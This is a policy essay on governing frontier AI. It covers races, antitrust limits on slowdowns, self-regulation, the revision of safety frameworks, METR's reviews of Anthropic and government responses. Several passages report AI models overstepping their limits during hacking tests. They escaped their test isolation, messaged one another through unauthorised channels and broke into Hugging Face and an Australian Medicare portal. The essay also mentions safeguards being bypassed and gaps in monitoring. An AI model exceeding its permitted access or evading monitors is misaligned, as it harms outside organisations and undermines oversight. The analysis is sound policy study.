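A company would struggle to escape such a rule by moving, because it would still want to sell to the customers it left behind. A rule on training might be easier to escape, since a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Nobody has tested this, because no Western government has yet required approval for a training run.

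### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, but argues that abandoning oversight would not bring them the promised durable lead, faster innovation or better security. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that abandoning oversight would help them win.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He is right that no single ability remains exclusive for long. But according to Epoch AI's figures, the United States has kept replacing its lost advantages with new ones since 2023, so its lead has lasted longer than he suggests. His opponents can also use a short lead to argue that a country only months ahead shouldn't waste any time. The disagreement is about how much a lead of a few months matters.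 It could matter a great deal if the first country to automate AI research would pull away permanently. Otherwise, both countries will soon have much the same models, and the lead will matter mainly to shareholders.

Abiri says well-designed rules often help innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Both companies also received generous subsidies. Evidence from other industries supports his claim for light duties but not for licensing.

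His argument about security is better. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier in the next few years, and later to encourage countries to deploy systems they can't control. The year after he wrote, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. A larger lead over China would not have prevented either break-in. Rules that make developers protect their models from theft also help preserve the lead, because a spy who copies an American model closes the gap immediately.

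Still, American safety rules can't stop an attacker from using a Chinese model, and Abiri's advice that the only way to win is "not to play" doesn't cover the case where China races anyway. His article is a good reply to people who want to dismantle oversight altogether, but a weaker one to those who accept testing and fear a long unilateral slowdown.

### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

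The companies in the table could avoid the trap by agreeing to be careful, but competition law makes this dangerous. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to delay products or limit output is close to the standard example of one. A company can face fines of $100 million or more, executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

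Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Antitrust enforcers have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. An agreement among AI developers to release models more slowly could protect the public or just let the developers earn more from their existing models, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

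Each company may still slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, and companies can usually share findings about dangers and safeguards. Congress could give the legal help that Amodei wants through a narrow exemption that covers named safety measures, expires after a year or two and requires officials to attend the meetings. Setting the limit by law would be simpler, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other.

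### The hotline, and what a joint limit would need

No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so a limit on both would need an agreement between them. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that by mid-November there was still no public account of who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

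The hotline could prevent one kind of disaster, in which an AI system escapes from a company in one country and attacks computers in the other, and the attack looks like an act of war. It doesn't limit what either side builds. Each side also has a reason to keep quiet, because warning a rival about an incident reveals what the model can do.

Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules while Xi called for coordination on safety. At the same summit, they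 agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, though neither country can easily check whether the other complies.

A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check. Belfield would rely on inspections of the biggest data centres, as well as notice of large runs and a chip registry much like those in the plan for a worldwide pause. Auditors could also send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer could mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared run, and auditors could check for this without seeing the developer's work. Belfield expected the largest data centre of 2030 to need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people, so it would be difficult to hide.

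He wrote that in 2024 and assumed that progress would keep depending on enormous training runs. If developers can make a model much more capable with better methods, or spread a run across many small sites, inspectors who count chips will miss it. A limit on how quickly companies use new models for research would be even harder to check, because inspectors would have to know what the staff were doing with them. Amodei's answer for American companies is to embed evaluators in them, but it seems unlikely that either government would soon admit the other's evaluators to its best laboratories.

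But inspection doesn't have to be perfect. If the United States is seven months ahead and China secretly breaks a joint pause, American developers stay ahead as long as somebody notices within about seven months. China would have no such margin if the United States cheated, so it has more reason to insist on strict inspection before agreeing to pause.

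## Whether developers keep their own commitments

Rival governments insist on inspections because a promise that nobody checks is easy to break. Most of the safety promises AI developers have made go unchecked. The American chemical and nuclear industries each began regulating itself after a disaster of its own, and the nuclear industry got much more convincing results.

### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

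In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and worker safety that every member had to adopt. For the program's first decade or so, the association didn't require outside inspections or expel any company for ignoring the codes.

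Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using the toxic emissions that about 3,600 American plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They compared members with non-members, adjusting for each chemical's toxicity and each plant's size and line of business. Members tended to be heavier polluters already, and they reduced their emissions more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can join for its reputation without doing the work.

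Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds, although their companion study found that it raised toxic emissions. Companies seem to have kept the part of the promise that was in their interest anyway, since an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and frightens the neighbours of other chemical companies, while a little extra pollution costs the company almost nothing.

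Within a year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran American reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute's teams, which included staff from other companies' plants, inspected and graded every site. Once a year the chief executives met and saw everyone's grades.

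Embarrassment wasn't always enough to make a plant improve. The institute complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then wrote to the company's directors blaming its top managers, who soon left. The industry's insurer also required operators to belong to the institute and charged badly graded plants more. Under federal law, if an accident cost more than the plant's insurance covered, every other operator had to contribute.

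Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell during the 1980s. Rees had no group of non-members to compare with, and the regulator was getting stricter at the same time, so it is uncertain how much the institute contributed. But its members faced outside inspectors and a regulator that could close them down, and they had to help pay for accidents at other members' plants. Responsible Care's members faced none of these pressures, though they did share some of the damage to reputation when another member had an accident.

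AI developers share some of the risk from each other's models, because a catastrophe caused by one company would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. However, an AI developer can lose its customers to a careless competitor within days, whereas most electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies and could close a reactor for repairs without losing theirs.

### Scores for the White House and Seoul promises

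In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

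A zero for security could mean that a company has poor security or that it doesn't talk about it, and even a careful company has reasons to keep the details of its security private. The method rewards disclosure, so a company with a good communications department will score well. The average also includes companies such as Adobe and Palantir, which don't build frontier models.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve eventually did. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In July 2025, SaferAI, the French non-profit behind the study, rated Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

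SaferAI wants stricter risk management. A young industry was bound to score badly against a standard built for older industries, but the study found that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices other AI developers had already written down. A bigger weakness is that the study graded documents, so a developer could get full marks without doing anything it had written.

To judge conduct, it helps to look at promises that had a date or a number in them:

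- In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on controlling superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team responsible never got close to that, and OpenAI disbanded it that month.
- Google had promised to publish a report on every significant new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.
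- xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final framework and finished in August. One of the framework's conditions for releasing a model was that it lie less than half the time on a particular test of honesty.

These are three of many promises, and people notice failures more than compliance. But OpenAI's promise was the most expensive of the three, and the company fell far short of it.

### How the frameworks changed

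Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed the security standard for its most capable models by narrowing the range of insiders it had to protect the models' parameters against. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. A standard doesn't restrain a company much if the company relaxes it just before having to meet it, though this change may have been sensible, since few companies can stop a determined employee who has legitimate access.

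Anthropic made the larger change on February 24, 2026, when it dropped the pledge to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *TIME*, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In place of the old pledge, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and a published roadmap of safety work.

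The other two leading developers had already made similar exceptions for competition.

| Revision | Strengthened or added | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels for each dangerous capability | Following the framework may depend on whether rivals adopt similar rules |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reports on whether safeguards work | Persuasion no longer a tracked danger; requirements can fall in response to a rival's release |
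| Anthropic, May 2025 | | Fewer kinds of insider to guard against |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation and models that resist shutdown; review of some internal uses | |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk reports, outside review, roadmap | Pledge to pause unilaterally |

Developers have mostly added duties to test, report and explain, while weakening the ones that could force them to stop. This is what one would expect if they drop promises when the promises become burdensome. It is also hard to reconcile with the agreement all three companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

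In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly and gave competition as its reason. Quietly breaking the pledge would have done more damage to everyone's ability to rely on frameworks. California may also have influenced the timing, since a published framework had become legally binding there eight weeks earlier.

Anthropic has kept revising since. It lists three more versions by the end of May, and another took effect in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer that is free to revise quickly can also move a threshold as its models approach it.

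Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI developers' self-regulation with the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator. AI developers likewise define, carry out and enforce the policies that are supposed to constrain them. Each release that causes no disaster makes it easier to justify relaxing those policies further, even when everyone involved is sincere. Sincerity clearly isn't a sufficient safeguard, but Barkett and colleagues chose three famous failures, so we can't infer from their cases how often this gradual relaxation ends badly.

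### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has checked more of Anthropic's claims about itself than anyone else outside the company. The first of these checks was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured mainly by evidence that appeared later, including its own tests.

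The next review covered the danger that a model might pursue goals its developer doesn't want in a setting where that could do great harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July. They based this mostly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

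The assurance that models are safe because their capabilities are limited stops holding as the models improve. METR has now twice found that the company's conclusion was probably right but its reasoning was poor. A company that reaches the right conclusion by a weak method may not notice when that conclusion is no longer true.

The review also counts in Anthropic's favour. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote it under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any passage, but the company did neither. They made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not change their conclusions.

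### The threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress in its models. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, however, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report.

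METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore defensible, but it gave readers a false impression of how far away the threshold was.

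METR published its own investigation the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

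Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no additional redactions mattered to its conclusions except where noted.

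Anthropic's reason is good, though also convenient. Publishing details that could speed up AI research is unlikely to promote safety. But this explains only why the public can't have the evidence. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, also refused to give the unredacted report to a committee of British MPs, though she accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The nuclear institute kept its inspection reports confidential too, but the regulator could read them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, which would solve the problem without helping any competitor.

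On November 10, five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found the announcement in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, but found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had also told investors that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may be why Anthropic was franker there than in the August report.

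Meeting the threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. Under its 2025 framework, the company needed much stronger security before it could go beyond a similar threshold. Under the current framework, it plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to monitor people and models for suspicious behaviour, and test its safeguards more rigorously. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Three weeks later, it delayed its next big training run, although its commitments did not require it to.

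### Evaluators inside the building

In October 2026, Anthropic began admitting METR staff as embedded evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six received office space and company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture.

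This is more than most developers have allowed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance and put the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. It recommends that the leading developers soon reach the second level, which involves more access to non-public information and scrutiny of the whole company. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

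In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, mainly because Anthropic can end their arrangement whenever it likes. METR also has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and the two groups share a research centre. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, and Gyges traces part of its funding to investors in Anthropic.

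The charge of dependence is weaker now than when Gyges made it in September, because an evaluator beholden to a company wouldn't have written "far from adequate" a month later. The points about size and authority still stand. METR itself acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of the acceleration team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR can only publish its findings, whereas nuclear inspectors had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

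Even so, outside scrutiny has already turned up an incident that Anthropic had missed. On July 30, the company reported three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but an outside partner's mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts, but in August, while collecting transcripts to show METR, staff found a batch the search had missed, containing a fourth break-in.

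Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had already admitted a failure of operational security and said its models were too willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

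The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate problem on August 4. In nine of its 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

These reports deserve credit, though perhaps not full credit. Anthropic had to notify the organisations its models broke into, any of which could have gone public, and the British institute published first. The very large second search deserves more credit, because nobody outside the company would have known if Anthropic had stopped at four.

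### Sincere restraint and cheap restraint

A costly act doesn't prove a company's good intentions, because the company may get much of the cost back in publicity. Suppose a delay loses a developer $300 million in sales. If the delay earns it goodwill from customers and Congress worth $400 million, even a company that cared nothing for safety would delay. If the goodwill is worth only $100 million, a company would have to value the extra safety at more than $200 million to choose the delay.

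By this standard, Anthropic's training delay is weak evidence, since its shares rose on the news. Letting METR publish a damning review is stronger evidence, because the review embarrassed the company about five weeks after its chief executive's essay asking the whole industry to submit to evaluators. But Anthropic also had a reason not to veto the review, since a veto would have looked terrible if it had leaked.

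Anthropic's pledge to pause required almost no sacrifice in 2023, when no model was near the dangerous levels, so outsiders could learn little from it until models got close and the company had to decide whether to keep it. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, but in April it held back Mythos even though no pledge of that kind still required it to. A company's past promises seem to be a poor guide to its conduct, which may be either less or more cautious than they suggest.

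Anthropic makes itself wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors, and wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Its motive is unclear from these positions alone. It may sincerely want the longer wait but fear losing the race if it waits alone, or it may want credit for supporting a rule it doesn't expect to pass. If Congress took up a bill with the longer wait, Anthropic's decision whether to lobby for it would show which explanation was right.

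A more direct measure is how a developer divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Chips used for one can't be used for the other, so the choice involves a sacrifice, and publicity doesn't change the total. OpenAI's failed 20% promise was about this division. METR had planned to check the division at Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good commercial reason, and people will always argue about which research counts as safety. A developer could settle most of that argument by publishing its definition of safety research and a target share in advance, then letting its evaluators report each quarter whether it had met the target.

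## What happens with neither law nor self-regulation

Outsiders can at least criticise a developer for breaking a promise. The American drug industry in 1937 shows what can happen when neither a promise nor a law requires a company to test for safety. That autumn, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison similar to antifreeze, and had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and scent but not whether it was safe to drink. More than 100 people died after taking it.

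No law required a safety test, and Massengill's owner denied that the company was responsible. Federal inspectors could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which meant the product should have contained alcohol. A rival that tested its own version on animals first would have lost months of sales.

A frontier developer with no safety framework and no legal duties wouldn't have to look for dangerous abilities or tell anyone about an accident. People it harmed would have no written standard to judge its conduct by, and most of the evidence would be on its computers. Criminal law might not help them either. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly, which is hard to show when a model did it unasked. Careful developers would also lose business to careless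 ones, as in the race between two companies that both cut safety.

### How small departures become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had known for years that the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were eroding. Because each shuttle returned, managers gradually came to treat the erosion as acceptable. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof had reversed by then, and the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

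Space shuttles had flown 24 successful missions before the Challenger disaster. Even if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row, so the record was much weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed at the time.

Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions that let this happen, and they think all four apply to AI developers. Staff are under pressure to deliver. They take a lack of disasters as proof of safety. Warnings stay in one part of the organisation and don't reach anyone who could act on them. Outside overseers grow too close to the people whose work they oversee.

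Government was involved in all three of Barkett and colleagues' historical cases, though. NASA was a government agency, and federal regulators had licensed the Three Mile Island reactor and certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The paper therefore can't show that law prevents this kind of drift. Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules would be enough, because people can drift while following every procedure. They put more faith in independent investigators and in safety staff whom product managers can't overrule. Without either law or self-regulation, the problem would presumably be worse, because whatever companies usually did would be the only standard.

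They also suggest telling drift from honest learning by checking whether a developer changes its safety policy after new safety findings or after competitive events. By that test, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause looks like drift, because the company blamed competition. OpenAI's changes after its models attacked Hugging Face look more like learning.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

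Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including one it never intended to release. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and had tried to seal the tests off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got online, shared discoveries with one another through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face's systems looking for answers to the test. They obtained some private data, but the break-in didn't improve their scores.

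OpenAI had received a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw a model using the internet and exchanging messages, though it shouldn't have been able to do either. In early July, the models' activity caused an outage, but the leaders handling it didn't know how significant those messages were. Security staff fixed the faults they had found, and testing resumed within days.

OpenAI also had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, which it used on much of its other work but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

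A warning that didn't reach the right people, followed by a quick repair and a return to work, fits both the pattern Vaughan described and an ordinary mistake by a busy company. Barkett and colleagues concede that such signs are consistent with drift but don't prove it.

Hugging Face's own staff detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own models until July 20. For the next few weeks, outsiders depended on OpenAI to disclose what had happened. Fortune (2026) reported that the company promised a technical report without giving a date and that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging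 Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

OpenAI published its report on August 26. The AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. That is much more openness than Massengill showed, and it deserves credit, but a company with less to gain from looking responsible could have said almost nothing.

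### The Medicare portal

While reviewing older tests after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI discovered that one of its models had also broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. The model accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

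The Australian government learned of this on September 10, 84 days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Guardian* and others, OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion until the middle of August, about 58 days after it happened. It then took about 26 more days to tell anyone, because it wanted to finish investigating first. The company has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

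A law requiring a report within 15 days of discovery would have brought the news forward by only about 11 days. A duty to monitor the tests as they ran could have eliminated most of the other 58 days of delay. Public anger was mostly about the late notice, but the failure to monitor the tests caused more of the delay.

OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox that officials checked once a day. They read it the next day, took four more days to tell the country's cybersecurity agency, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. If companies have a duty to report, governments also need staff who are ready to receive the reports.

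### The rules that already applied

These incidents don't show what happens without any rules, because OpenAI had a safety framework and California's S.B. 53 had been in force since January. But nobody was injured in the Hugging Face hack, and the state said the hack didn't meet the law's narrow threshold for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Three weeks later, a watchdog group called the Midas Project argued that OpenAI might be violating the existing version by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

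The incidents are therefore evidence about weak rules. They suggest that a framework doesn't help much if it doesn't lead staff to monitor their riskiest tests, and that a reporting law doesn't help much if it leaves out near misses. With no rules at all, the public would probably still have learned about the Hugging Face incident, because the company announced it, but the Medicare break-in might never have come out.

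### Writing the rules after the accident

A government that has prepared nothing will still have to act after a serious accident, and it may act badly. But within a year of the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the law worked fairly well. Congress had been arguing over a drug bill since 1933, so it had a text to work from when the deaths changed people's minds.

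Nuclear power had a harder time. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for almost a year, then required changes at existing plants and those under construction. Changing a reactor's design is fairly cheap before construction starts, but once it is half built, a change can mean tearing out finished work while the owner pays interest on billions of dollars.

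The Shoreham plant on Long Island is the best-known casualty. Its owner began building it in 1973. After the accident, the commission required an emergency plan for the area around each plant, and in 1983 the local county decided that Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part. The rule, written during construction, in effect gave the county a veto over a nearly finished reactor. The plant cost about $6 billion and never sold any power commercially. The county may have been right about evacuation, but that question should have been settled before construction began.

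The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island explains only part of the decline of American nuclear power. Utilities had been cancelling reactors for years before it because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Some of the requirements introduced after the accident, such as better control rooms and operator training, were clearly worth having.

The nuclear industry had needed federal licences since the 1950s, but regulators had concentrated on large pipes breaking, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with minor faults and a valve that stuck open. The accident is good evidence that late rules cost more than early ones, but poor evidence that early rules prevent a crackdown, since they can be aimed at the wrong danger. A frontier AI law that covers only deaths and injuries has some of the same weakness.

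### The order against Fable 5

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows what intervention can look like without a statute, although it followed a reported weakness rather than an accident. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely on June 9. On June 12, it received an export-control directive to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order that made federal vetting voluntary. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the directive the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

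The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

Officials had reportedly found ways around Fable 5's safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic said the letter didn't specify the concern, but it believed the government had seen a technique for getting the model to find a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic is hardly neutral here, and officials may have known something they couldn't put in a letter. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

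If the danger had been serious, acting within three days would have been an achievement, but export controls were a strange way to address it. A way around a model's safeguards is as dangerous when an American criminal uses it as when a foreign one does, so a test of nationality doesn't separate safe users from unsafe ones. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but complained that the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That position serves Anthropic's interests, but it also seems right. A statute could have required officials to give their reasons, limited the order to the risky functions, and set a date for a decision.

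*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need to check the nationality of AI users. These checks would cost companies money without making any model safer.

### What a crackdown costs compared with steady rules

A company can plan around a 30-day review, but neither it nor a customer that has just moved its work to the new model can plan around an order that arrives without warning.

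This argument supports some rules much better than others. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an accident leads the government to take a developer's newest model off the market for six months. If the model is worth $1 billion a month to society, as in the earlier examples, the expected loss is $300 million a year. Reporting and monitoring rules that cost $30 million a year would pay for themselves if they reduced that chance from 5% to 4.5%.

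Month-long reviews of three models a year would cost $3 billion, ten times the total expected loss from crackdowns. Fear of a crackdown is therefore a good argument for light rules, but it can't justify mandatory reviews. The harm those reviews prevent has to justify their cost.

### What fills the gap

In the meantime, government lawyers are using general laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several developers. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, mentioned reports at the start of October that the investigation was likely to escalate. Later that month, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

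The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Because deception involves telling people something untrue, a developer that breaks a published safety promise faces more legal risk than one that never made a promise. To prove unfairness, the agency has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. That is hard to show in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI says its customers weren't affected. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation, so it has to obtain an order and wait for the company to break it.

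State attorneys general have moved faster:

- On August 3, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).
- Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws.
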